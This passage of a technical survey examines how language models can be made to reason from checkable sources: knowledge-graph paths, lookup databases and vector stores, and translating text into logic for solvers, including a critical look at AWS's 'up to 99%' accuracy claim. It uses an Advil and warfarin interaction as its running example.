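A path can also exist in the graph without supporting the answer. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the constrained model followed a link from Ferguson to his child Thomas, then another from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but parents of the same child aren't necessarily married, and for a child of an earlier marriage the same two links would lead to the former spouse. The path passes a source check, to the extent that Freebase is reliable, but fails the step check.

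*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) scores models' reasoning paths separately from their final answers. The researchers first showed models a question, its answer and a path, and asked whether the path was valid. Invalid paths had a wrong entity, had their steps in the wrong order, or belonged to another question. ChatGPT judged about 90% of the paths correctly on CWQ. The researchers then had models write their own steps, one fact per step, and matched each step to the most similar triple in the Freebase knowledge graph. A path passed if every match was close enough, each step began where the last one ended, and the final answer was right.

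Models gave right answers noticeably more often than they gave valid paths, and the gap widened as models grew. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models may know the answer without having to reason. That is plausible, but their measure could produce a similar pattern by itself, because it counts a true step as an error if Freebase lacks the fact, and larger models probably know more facts that are missing from Freebase.

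The matching can also be too lenient. A step's score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how closely its wording, first entity and second entity match the triple. A step passes if it scores at least 0.7. A step with nearly the right wording (0.9), the right person (1.0) and the wrong city (0.2) scores exactly 0.7 and passes. The team compared its automatic scores with human judgements and reports good accuracy. But the matching tests only the written steps, so even a perfect score would not show whether those steps produced the answer.

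Changing what the model receives gives more direct evidence. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo and colleagues replaced the planned paths with random ones from the same graph. They measured F1, which combines the share of the given answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the system gives. The results were as follows:

| What the model read | F1 on WebQSP | F1 on CWQ |
|---|---|---|
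| Planned paths | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| No paths | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Random paths | 35.2 | 37.6 |

So the answers did depend on the paths, and on WebQSP the model did much worse with random paths than from memory alone. The paper says random plans are worse than none, which holds for WebQSP but not for CWQ. This is evidence of faithfulness in the second sense, but only on average. The model reads several paths and then writes an explanation that cites one of them. To show that the cited path mattered, someone would have to delete its triples and rerun the question, as with F2 in the Advil derivation.

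Sun and colleagues found that, among the correct answers Think-on-Graph gave on three question sets, about 20% relied only on the model's memory and about 7% combined memory with paths from the knowledge graph. An answer may therefore not have come from the path printed beside it.

### Letting a program produce the answer

Shrestha and Kim (2025) avoid most of the problem in *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* by having GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, write only the plan. A program then follows the plan through the graph and returns whatever it reaches. The model does not produce the answer, so deleting a triple that the answer depends on changes the answer on the next run. From the plan onwards, this design passes the faithfulness check for the same reason that an inference engine does.

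The plan still needs checking, but a person can read it quickly. To find the genres of other films by the writers of *Inception*, the program must go from the film to its writers, from the writers back to their films, and from those films to their genres. The paper also prints a shorter plan, written by → has genre, which omits the step from writers back to films and so would look for the genre of a person. The program would do each lookup correctly but find nothing.

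With GPT-5-mini as planner, the method reached an F1 above 0.90 on MetaQA, a set of questions about films. But MetaQA is easy for such a method, because its graph has nine kinds of relation, against about 20,000 in Freebase, and each question marks the entity to start from. Returning everything at the end of the path works badly on Freebase. When Luo and colleagues tried it with their trained plans, only 47% of the returned answers were right on WebQSP, and 19% on CWQ. The figures were 75% and 58% when a model picked among the paths, so usable answers from a large, untidy graph depend on a step that nobody can check.

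Shrestha and Kim found that answers from the graph beat answers from the models' memory. Part of that advantage comes from the task, because a correct answer had to match one film database, and a model can know a lot about films without knowing what that database lists.

The gains were smaller on two multiple-choice question sets. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, constrained paths from a medical graph, and its accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 75% to 79%. On commonsense questions it rose from 91% to 94%. A strong model probably gains less accuracy from a graph of common facts than from one of facts that are new, private or obscure. But a graph can make an answer traceable even when the model would have answered correctly without it.

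### When triples are missing or wrong

Graph methods have an advantage on WebQSP and CWQ because both sets come from Freebase, so the graph usually contains the answer. Sun and colleagues measured what happens with a less convenient graph. On samples of 1,000 questions, they ran Think-on-Graph with ChatGPT on Freebase and then on Wikidata:

| Graph | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 37.6 |
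| Freebase | 76.2 | 58.8 |
| Wikidata | 68.6 | 54.9 |

On WebQSP, changing the graph to Wikidata removed more than half of the gain. Wikidata is large and well maintained, but it may lack some of the needed facts, name its relations differently, or be harder to search because of its size.

The three designs also handle gaps in the graph differently. Think-on-Graph falls back on the model's memory, which keeps accuracy up but leaves the answer without support from the graph. A constrained model must write a path that exists in the graph. If F4 were missing from the Advil graph, the model could write only that ibuprofen is an NSAID or that warfarin is an anticoagulant, and it would then guess the rest. A program that runs a fixed plan would return nothing. Of the three results, this reflects the gap most accurately, as long as the user makes the open-world assumption and reads it as "unknown".

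A wrong triple produces a wrong answer that looks right, because the path is grounded in the graph and the answer follows from it. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the system gave an outdated name for a baseball team's spring training stadium. The printed path included the triple with the old name, so a user could find and correct it. The ability to trace and correct errors this way is the best argument for these systems, but it depends on someone suspecting the answer enough to check the path.

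Errors in the questions and their reference answers also distort the scores. Two examples that *Reasoning on Graphs* presents as failures of ChatGPT are open to dispute. One asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. ChatGPT named Sportsman's Park, where the St. Louis Cardinals played in 1946, while the reference answer is Busch Stadium, their later home. The wording arguably favours Busch Stadium, but ChatGPT interpreted the question differently rather than inventing an answer. The graph also lists Roger Dean Stadium for the team, so the path alone couldn't determine the answer. The other asks about the government of "the country with Northern District". The reference answer is for Israel, but ChatGPT reasonably asked which country the user meant.

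In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) ran a larger audit on three other sets of multi-step questions about text passages. They had a model turn the passages into triples, then looked for a path from the question to the official answer. They found none for 3% of the validation questions in HotpotQA, 7% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 14% in MuSiQue. These figures probably overstate the faults in the questions, because the search also fails when the model misses a triple that the passage supports.

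### Graphs that a model extracts from documents

Most organizations have documents but no knowledge graph. GraphRAG is the common name for having a language model build a graph from documents and then using that graph to answer questions. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant material and giving it to the model before it answers.) The model usually starts by listing the triples in each passage. It may read the passage again for triples it missed, and then it merges different names for the same thing, such as "USA" and "United States".

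Each stage can introduce errors into the store. Extraction could turn the sentence "Do not take Advil with warfarin unless your doctor agrees" into (Advil, take with, warfarin). Merging could wrongly treat Advil and Advil PM as one product, and the graph would then list a sleep aid among Advil's ingredients. Only the stricter source check, which compares an entry with the original wording, would catch these mistakes, so a link to the exact sentence is much more useful than a link to the document.

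Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, measured how much such errors reduce accuracy. Each question gives a short story about a family and asks how two people in the story are related. A neural network trained to reason over family graphs answered 60.7% correctly when given the true triples. Its accuracy fell to 24.9% when Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 extracted the triples from the story.

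The extraction found about 71% of the true facts per story. If each fact had an independent 71% chance of being found, a chain of two links would be complete about half the time and a chain of four about a quarter of the time. So a graph that looks mostly complete can still fail on most questions that need several steps. Larger models should miss fewer facts, but longer chains would still be less likely to be complete.

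Correct triples weren't enough for the small models either. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 16.1% of the questions correctly from the story alone and 20.8% when the prompt also contained all the true triples. When the prompt included the correct relation as a hint, the model still gave that relation only 63% of the time.

*SAFE* checks reasoning steps without building a permanent store. The model writes each step as one triple, and a second model compares it with the passages before the first model continues. If the passages don't support the step, the second model explains the problem and asks for a revision. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters averaged 76.7% accuracy without checking and 75.2% when each checked its own steps. The separate checker raised accuracy by 8.8 points.

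Kwon and colleagues' results call for some caution because they tested only on questions for which their own extraction had found a path. They also used one model, gpt-oss-120b, to filter the questions, create training data for the checker and grade the answers. The share of answers that matched the reference word for word, which doesn't depend on that grader, rose by a similar 9.1 points. The checker is still a language model, so its approval is weaker evidence than a program's exact match against a stored triple.

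Another approach is to clean the graph after building it. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks one triple at a time. It reads the definitions of the entities and the relation, looks at neighbouring triples, searches Wikipedia and the web, and then reports whether the triple is correct, along with its evidence. It classified 87.1% of triples correctly on a test drawn from Freebase and 93.6% on one drawn from Wikidata.

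Half of the triples in those tests were false, a far higher share than in most graphs people would want to use. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 triples are wrong and that the system is right 87.1% of the time on true and false triples alike. It would flag 87 wrong triples and 116 correct ones, so deleting every flagged triple would remove more true facts than errors. Ma and colleagues also made their false triples by swapping in another entity of the same type, and errors such as a lost "not" or a bad merge may be harder to spot.

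## Keeping facts in a database instead of the weights

The models in the previous section had already learned many of the facts in their graphs, so a checker often couldn't tell whether an answer came from the printed path or from memory. Some researchers try to avoid this by training models to look up facts in a database and memorize as few as possible.

### Can a language model be the knowledge base?

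An earlier idea was to leave the facts in the weights and query the model as if it were a database. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues turned triples and question-answer pairs into sentences with a missing word. They scored each model by how highly it ranked the right word in a fixed list. According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, was competitive with systems trained for the task.

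Such scores are only a lower bound, because they depend on how the prompt is worded. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) explains that a model may do badly on "Obama is a ___ by profession" and better on "Obama worked as a ___". A database returns the same value every time for the same entity and relation.

Facts are much harder to delete from weights than from a database, just as they are harder to edit and trace to a source, as the first section showed. If a person asks a company to remove their data, the company can quickly delete a database entry. Removing the same fact from weights usually takes more training, which can damage related knowledge. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) reports that studies of such removal have tended to find traces left behind.

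Early designs gave the model an external store but left facts in its weights. kNN-LM (2020) searches a store of text for passages similar to the current text and mixes the words that followed them into the model's prediction. RETRO (2022) retrieves chunks of text and processes them through extra attention layers. Facts as Experts (2020) is closer to a knowledge base because its memory holds triples that people can add or overwrite without retraining the model.

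### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed the training itself. (Later papers call these models "limited memory" language models.) GPT-4o first marked the facts in a small set of passages. The team used these to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which then marked about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The marked facts became a database of 54.6 million triples, and each one also appeared in the training text as a lookup:

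> Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make every token in the text more likely. Zhao and colleagues left the returned values out of this calculation, so the quantity that training minimizes is

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t outside V,

where V contains the returned values and the marker that closes each lookup. The model therefore gains nothing from being able to predict the date inside the brackets. It does learn to write the query and to repeat the date afterwards, which takes no memory because the date has just appeared.

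When the finished model writes a query, a program finds the most similar entry in the database and inserts its value. If no entry is similar enough, the program returns "unknown". The match has to be approximate because the database has 8.5 million different relation names for 9.5 million entities. No ontology standardizes these names, so "birth date" and "date of birth" could be separate relations.

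A follow-up, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), drops the written query. When the model needs a fact, it writes a marker, and a program uses the model's internal state at that point, a long list of numbers, as the query. The database returns a phrase copied from a source document and linked to it. It has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion with other web pages added.

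The table compares each design with an ordinary model of the same size and training text. In the biography test, a second model splits each biography into single claims, and the score is the percentage of them that a trusted source supports. In the completion test, the model finishes a factual sentence.

| Design and test | Ordinary model | Lookup model | Lookup model, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
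| Written queries (382M parameters), biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Written queries, completion | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Vector queries (360M parameters), biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Vector queries, completion | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |

The biographies improved greatly. With written queries, the 382-million-parameter model scored close to the 34.0 of Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. But Zhao and colleagues made lookups more likely during the biography test and forced one at each blank in the completion test, so the scores don't show how well the model decides when to look something up. The lookup models did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of general language understanding, though with models this small, trained only on Wikipedia, neither kind scored far above chance.

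Feldman and colleagues also report a score of 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions. This is about the same as GPT-4o-mini's score and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. However, the benchmark is meant to measure what models know from memory, so this compares a small model with a database to large models without one.

A fairer comparison is with an ordinary model of the same size that receives four Wikipedia passages with each question. The lookup model scored higher than that model on SimpleQA Verified (21.7% against 15.3%) and on questions about obscure entities (50.6% against 33.9%). But the ordinary model did better on general trivia (42.5% against 36.9%) and much better on sentence completion (86.4% against 54.5%). Accuracy alone doesn't clearly favour the lookup model, so the main reason to train a model this way is control over its facts.

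### Which facts stay in the weights

The last column of the first table gives a rough idea of what the weights still hold. With the database off, Zhao and colleagues' model completed 38.5% of the sentences, about three quarters of the ordinary model's score. It could probably guess some of these from the wording. Still, their claim that the model "does not memorize factual answers" is too strong, and elsewhere they say that some knowledge remains.

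Even this test may miss knowledge in the weights, because a model can hold an answer that it never writes, as Gekhman and colleagues found in the experiments described in the first section. Switching the store off also puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained on, which may lower its score for reasons other than missing knowledge.

Some facts remain in the weights because the marking program missed them. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the marking in 25 documents, and it found that the program had missed only 19 of 723 facts, or about 3%. But the model can still learn missed facts in the ordinary way if they occur often in the training text.

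Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave general facts, such as that Napoleon had a mother, in the weights, and move specific ones, such as his birth date, to the database. For the question about Advil and warfarin, such a model could look up F1, F2 and F3. But rule R1, that an NSAID taken with an anticoagulant raises the risk of bleeding, is not a fact about one entity, so the model would have to supply it from its weights, and the rule wouldn't appear in the log of lookups.

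### Deleting and editing an entry

Both teams tested deletion on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They removed the database entries behind 5% of the questions and compared the result with a model that had never trained on those questions. The two did not differ significantly on a statistical test, and the deletion did not reduce the model's other abilities. The best competing method, which retrains the weights, did reduce the model's general ability somewhat.

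Deletion is easier in this test than in practice because the invented authors appear nowhere else in the training text. Facts about a real person may occur in thousands of documents, so the same fact can have many entries with different wordings, and someone has to find them all to delete it.

A deletion can also have unexpected effects. If someone deletes F1, the closest remaining match for (Advil, contains) might be an entry for Advil PM, which also contains a sleep aid. If nothing is close enough, Feldman and colleagues' model continues from its weights, so it might still write "ibuprofen". *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* proposes measuring these two effects separately, which is more informative than testing only whether the answer has changed.

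Zhao and colleagues say that editing a fact is as simple as deleting one, but they measured only deletion. Feldman and colleagues provide some indirect support. Among 45 wrong answers about obscure entities, they found only one where the model had retrieved the right value and failed to use it. In 32 cases the lookup returned the wrong thing, and in 12 the model never looked up the relevant fact. So the model would probably use an edited value if the lookup found it. But these models have no inference engine to update related entries. If somebody changed Advil's ingredient to acetaminophen, which isn't an NSAID, a separate entry calling Advil an NSAID would stay unchanged.

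### Turning triples into vectors

*KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) adds a store of facts to an existing language model without retraining it from scratch. The method uses attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. An attention layer gives every token a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

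KBLaM adds one key and one value for each triple. For F1, a separate program would turn "the active ingredient of Advil" into a key and "ibuprofen" into a value, and small trained matrices would convert both to the form that each layer uses. With M triples, the output for token n is

y = (Σₘ aₘuₘ + Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ) / (Σₘ aₘ + Σᵢ bᵢ), with aₘ = exp(q′·kₘ/√D) and bᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√D).

The index m runs over the triples and i over the tokens up to n. The vectors u and v are value vectors, q is the token's usual query, q′ is a second query trained for reading triples, and D is the number of entries in each vector. If the number of triples, M, is large, attention to them would outweigh attention to the question, so KBLaM multiplies each aₘ by 100/M when it answers.

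The team left the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unchanged and trained only the new matrices. The training questions were about 120,000 triples that a GPT model had invented, with 10 to 100 in the store at a time. The values were deliberately unrelated to the names, so Llama couldn't predict them.

KBLaM could then use more than 10,000 triples on one graphics processor, whereas putting the triples in the prompt used up the memory at about 200. On new, invented triples, its answers were about as good as when the triples were in the prompt. On triples drawn from the emails of Enron, a collapsed American energy company, its answers were worse, though still better than without a store. The vectors also lose detail, and Wang and colleagues warn that exact names and numbers can come out wrong, which would be dangerous in a store of drug names and doses.

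Each triple is encoded independently, so editing or deleting one only requires replacing or removing its two vectors. The main experiments don't test individual edits, but the team generated a new store for each test question, so the answers must have come largely from the store. Unlike a lookup model, KBLaM removes nothing from the weights, so deleting a triple doesn't delete what Llama learned in training.

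*KARLA* (2026) points out that KBLaM suits only small knowledge bases because it compares every question with every triple. *AtlasKV* (2025) reduces this computation so that it grows with the cube root of the number of triples. A knowledge base with a thousand times as many triples would then need only about ten times as much computation.

### When the store and the weights disagree

If someone changed F2 to state that ibuprofen is an antibiotic, an inference engine would use the new entry, but Llama's weights would still link ibuprofen with NSAIDs. KBLaM's training included no such conflicts, because it used invented names that Llama had no prior information about. *TokenMem* (2026) also lists KBLaM among the systems that were neither trained nor tested on conflicts, and describes language models' behaviour in such cases as unpredictable.

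*Task Matters* (2025) finds that these conflicts do little harm on tasks that need little knowledge but substantially lower performance on tasks that need a lot. Models don't seem to have a fixed way to settle a contradiction even when both facts are in the weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looks for a general mechanism and finds that the answer seems to depend on which fact the prompt activates more strongly. Cyc, by contrast, chooses between arguments using rules that a person can read.

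Giving a model an external source of facts early in training may help it use new evidence. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that could search the web throughout its initial training. It adjusted its predictions to new evidence more readily than a comparable model did, even when the evidence contradicted its training text.

Following the store is not always right, since an entry may be wrong. *Task Matters* warns against both trusting the supplied text blindly and relying only on the weights. But a model that follows the store is easier to check, because a person can find and correct the bad entry. A developer could also run each question with and without the store and have a person review the answers that differ.

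### Can a reader see which entry the model used?

Written queries let a reader see what the model looked up and what came back. In one of Zhao and colleagues' sample biographies, about the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the model looked up the year he joined a club, the database returned "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013". A reader can tell from the log that the year did not come from the database, but not from the finished biography alone.

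With vector queries, the reader can see the returned phrase and open its source, but can't read the query itself. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, Feldman and colleagues' model retrieved and repeated the name of a cinematographer, Philip Tannura. A written query might have shown whether the error was in the query or the search. But a version that wrote its queries as ordinary questions was less accurate, scoring 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified compared with 21.7% for the vector version.

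People can still read KBLaM's original triples, but the model uses only their vectors and never selects a single entry. Suppose one layer gives F1 a weight of 0.6 and an entry for Tylenol, which contains acetaminophen, a weight of 0.3. The layer's output then includes some of the vector for acetaminophen, even though F1 has the highest weight.

Wang and colleagues found that the triple with the highest weight in the 15th of Llama's 32 layers was usually the relevant one. This is useful evidence, but other layers can use triples too, and the model might have given the same answer from memory. Removing the triple and asking again, as with F2 in the Advil derivation, is a better test.

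## Translating text into logic that a solver can check

A path through a knowledge graph can't express a rule with two conditions, such as R1 in the Advil example. First-order logic can, and it is related to the language Cyc uses. Since 2023, several research groups have used language models to translate ordinary text into logical formulas, a task known as formalization. The groups then pass the formulas to a solver, a program that decides whether a conclusion follows from formal premises.

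### The Advil question as formulas

The process has three stages. The model writes the premises and the question as formulas, the solver tests them, and a model or a template puts the result back into words. A correct translation of the example is:

- F1: Contains(advil, ibuprofen)
- F2: NSAID(ibuprofen)
- F3: Anticoagulant(warfarin)
- R1: ∀d ∀a (NSAID(d) ∧ Anticoagulant(a) → RaisesRisk(d, a))
- R2: ∀p ∀d ∀a (Contains(p, d) ∧ RaisesRisk(d, a) → RaisesRisk(p, a))
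- R3: ∀p ∀a (RaisesRisk(p, a) ∧ ¬Approved(p, a) → ¬Safe(p, a))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". Approved(p, a) means that a doctor or pharmacist has approved taking p with a.

Suppose the user adds that nobody has approved the combination, which gives a seventh premise, N1: ¬Approved(advil, warfarin). To prove that Advil is not safe with warfarin, the solver adds the opposite, Safe(advil, warfarin), and tests whether all eight statements can be true together.

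1. RaisesRisk(ibuprofen, warfarin) (F2, F3, R1)
2. RaisesRisk(advil, warfarin) (F1, line 1, R2)
3. ¬Safe(advil, warfarin) (line 2, N1, R3)
4. Line 3 contradicts the added statement.

The eight statements can't all be true, so Advil is not safe with warfarin whenever the seven premises are true, which is what it means for that conclusion to follow from the premises.

If the user says nothing about approval, N1 is missing. The solver can then find one situation in which a doctor has approved and Advil is safe, and another in which nobody has approved and Advil isn't safe. Both fit the premises, so the answer changes to "unknown".

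This method "proves" every conclusion when the premises contradict each other, because premises that can't all be true still can't be after the solver adds another statement. A carefully designed system therefore first runs a consistency check on the premises alone.

### The systems of 2023

Four systems established this approach in 2023. In SatLM, by Ye, Chen and colleagues, the model only writes out the problem's constraints, and a solver finds the solution. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, by Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, the model writes its reasoning in a form that a program can run. Running that reasoning produces the answer, so the design passes the faithfulness check for the step from written reasoning to answer.

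Logic-LM, by Pan, Albalak and colleagues, supports several formal languages and sends the solver's error messages back to the model so it can try again. LINC, by Olausson, Gu and colleagues, translates each problem several times, runs the theorem prover Prover9 on each version, and takes a majority vote of the results.

Most systems that translate text into logic detect a bad translation only if it breaks the formal language's grammar or contradicts itself, according to *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper by An, Bayless and colleagues from Amazon Web Services. When they ran two of these systems on questions about policy documents, Logic-LM failed to produce a usable translation in 68% of runs and LINC in 41%. Both systems were designed for short logic problems, however.

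### Choosing a solver for each problem

*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines a solver with a knowledge graph. The graph has separate nodes for rules and constraints as well as for entities, so a search for "Alice" can also find a rule that doesn't name her. The system retrieves the entries near the question, and a language model discards those it classifies as irrelevant.

A router then picks a solver. Z3 handles arithmetic and puzzles with many constraints, Prover9 handles general first-order logic, and a lighter engine called Pyke handles simple chains of rules. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, writes the solver's input and gets up to three attempts.

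The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The Logic-LM column is mainly of historical interest.

| Question set | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | SymbolLKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (short stories with a conclusion to judge) | 70.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 35.1 | 43.0 | 57.9 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 90.8 |
| ProntoQA (artificial chains of rules) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
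| ProofWriter (facts and rules in simple English) | 68.1 | 79.7 | 73.6 |

Solvers helped most on puzzles with many constraints, where a model writing free text must track many possibilities. On ProntoQA, plain chain of thought beat Logic-LM by more than 15 points, so adding a solver can also reduce accuracy. Fan and colleagues attribute scoring below Logic-LM on FOLIO and ProofWriter to its use of prompts written for each question set. They describe the chain-of-thought baseline as a proprietary model, so the results being compared probably come from different models as well as different methods. SymbolLKG took about two minutes per problem.

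### Training a model on checked proofs

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the proofs themselves in Lean 4, a formal language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. For each question, the model generates an argument that the statement is true, then one that it is false, then one that the premises don't settle it. It attaches a Lean proof to either of the first two if it can.

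Training rewards a correct final answer and separately scores each argument, partly on whether Lean accepts its proof. When the trained model answers a question, it can use Lean's error messages to repair a rejected proof up to three times.

Across six question sets, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, rose from 90.0% to 96.5%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56.5% to 67.4%. The best competing training methods reached 94.7% with Qwen3 and 62.4% with Llama.

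Before any training, giving Qwen3 the premises in Lean and having it reason over them raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0%. Training with rewards for right answers then raised it to 92.7%, but training with random rewards raised it to 91.9%, so little of this further gain came from rewarding right answers.

Chen and colleagues kept a test question only if its translation passed Lean's checks. For true and false statements, Lean also had to have already accepted a proof. The scores therefore don't measure performance on questions that are hard to formalize. Repairs raised the share of translations that Lean could process from 58.0% to 99.6%, and the share of proofs it accepted from 42.3% to 76.4%. If every proof attempt fails, the model gives its own judgement, so an answer can be right without a proof.

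Chen and colleagues also point out that an accepted proof doesn't show that the formulas match the original English. The same is true of every system in this section.

### A valid proof from a mistranslated rule

Under R3, Advil is not safe with warfarin *unless* a doctor or pharmacist approves. Approval is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it. A model could easily write "safe exactly when approved" instead, using ↔ ("if and only if"), or put the condition the wrong way round. The table shows what the solver would conclude about Advil and warfarin in each case.

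| How the model writes R3 | Nobody has approved | A pharmacist has approved |
|---|---|---|
| RaisesRisk ∧ ¬Approved → ¬Safe (correct) | not safe | unknown |
| RaisesRisk → (Safe ↔ Approved) | not safe | safe |
| RaisesRisk ∧ Approved → ¬Safe | unknown | not safe |

Suppose a pharmacist approved the combination without knowing that the patient has a stomach ulcer. With the second version of R3, the solver assumes ¬Safe(advil, warfarin) and looks for a contradiction. It derives RaisesRisk(advil, warfarin) as before. The mistranslated rule then makes "safe" and "approved" equivalent for this combination, so the pharmacist's approval implies that Advil is safe. This contradicts the assumption, so the solver reports a proof that the patient can safely take Advil.

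The proof passes the step check because every line follows. The premises are consistent, the solver produced the answer from them, and R3 cites a real drug label. The error appears only when someone compares the formula with the label's wording, which is the stricter source check described earlier.

A missing premise is less dangerous with this kind of logic, because it can only turn a proof into "unknown".

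### What Amazon's 99% measures

Some systems use a solver to check an answer that a language model has already written. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) does this for chain of thought by translating each step into first-order logic and identifying the premises it depends on. In the free-text Advil answer, this could reveal the unstated premise that an irritated stomach can bleed. Such a check can show that the reasoning is valid, but not that the model used it to reach the answer.

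AWS sells a service of this type called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a policy, such as its refund terms, and a language model translates it into rules. The service then compares a chatbot's answers with those rules and reports what it finds, but the company decides whether to show, rewrite or withhold an answer.

For each answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, the solver returns one of four main verdicts:

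- Valid: the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.
- Invalid: the conclusion contradicts them.
- Satisfiable: the conclusion could be true or false.
- Impossible: the premises themselves contradict the policy.

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50 for entry, with a low-season price, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax, and credits that visitors can buy cheaply. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether they can visit in the low season, and it says no. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted that answer. The solver found that entry costs $35.75 without credits but about $35.34 with them, which the senior can afford.

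The service labelled the chatbot's answer "satisfiable", because a visitor who doesn't buy credits can't afford to enter. Most people would call the answer false, since the senior asked whether they *could* visit. The formula represents whether the park admits the visitor in a particular situation, but doesn't capture the sense of "can". The service was still right to withhold its approval.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) also advertises up to 99% accuracy. The closest figure in An and colleagues' paper is one they call soundness:

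soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

AWS's own researchers measured this on an unpublished test set. They took an existing set of questions about documents and made wrong answers by removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions. They ran each of the 563 items three times, using rules that no person had reviewed.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were right | Soundness |
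|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 86.4% | 98.0% |

A system can score high on soundness by approving very few answers, and one that rejected every answer would score 100%. AWS's service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, compared with 67% for approving every answer.

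An and colleagues argue that a wrong approval does more harm than an unnecessary referral to a person, which is reasonable for a bank or an insurer. But a user who sees an approved answer will want to know how often approvals are wrong. In this test, about one in 18 of the solver's approvals was wrong, compared with about one in 13 for the three language-model judges, which approved more than twice as many correct answers. The solver's approvals were more reliable than the judges', but by much less than "99%" suggests.

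When the service doesn't approve an answer, it can send the solver's findings back to the chatbot so that the chatbot can revise the answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. However, those approvals came from the service being tested, and repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to be approved.

In a similar experiment on the test set, three language-model judges rejected about two fifths of the revised answers that the service had approved. This figure overstates the error rate because the judges also reject many correct answers, but it is still a reason to check revisions with something other than the service.

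### Catching a bad translation

Comparing several translations, as AWS does, reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. Requiring only two of the three translations to agree recovered only 22 of the lost correct approvals and added four wrong ones.

Comparing the translations helps only if the translators make different mistakes. If all three read "unless" as "exactly when", they agree and the mistake goes unnoticed. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement as a sign that the source sentence is ambiguous, and uses an example on which the translations differ to help clarify it.

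*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses such differences to guide several models towards one formula in a logic for statements about time. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two test sets, but only after strict filtering had removed 48.43% of the original benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

Translating the formulas back into English lets people without training in logic review them. AWS's service does this with fixed templates such as "if … then …". For the mistranslated R3, a template would print that Advil is safe if and only if someone has approved it, an error a pharmacist should notice. A language model asked to paraphrase the formula might restore the familiar "unless" and hide the mistake. An and colleagues did not measure separately how many errors the templates help people find.

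A small study of Ryanair's refund policy measured the effect of human review as a whole. Reviewers could inspect the rules, try example questions, and have the solver generate test cases. After several hours of work, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong answers, down from two. But with only 18 wrong answers, the true rate of approving wrong answers could still be about 15%, and only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers.

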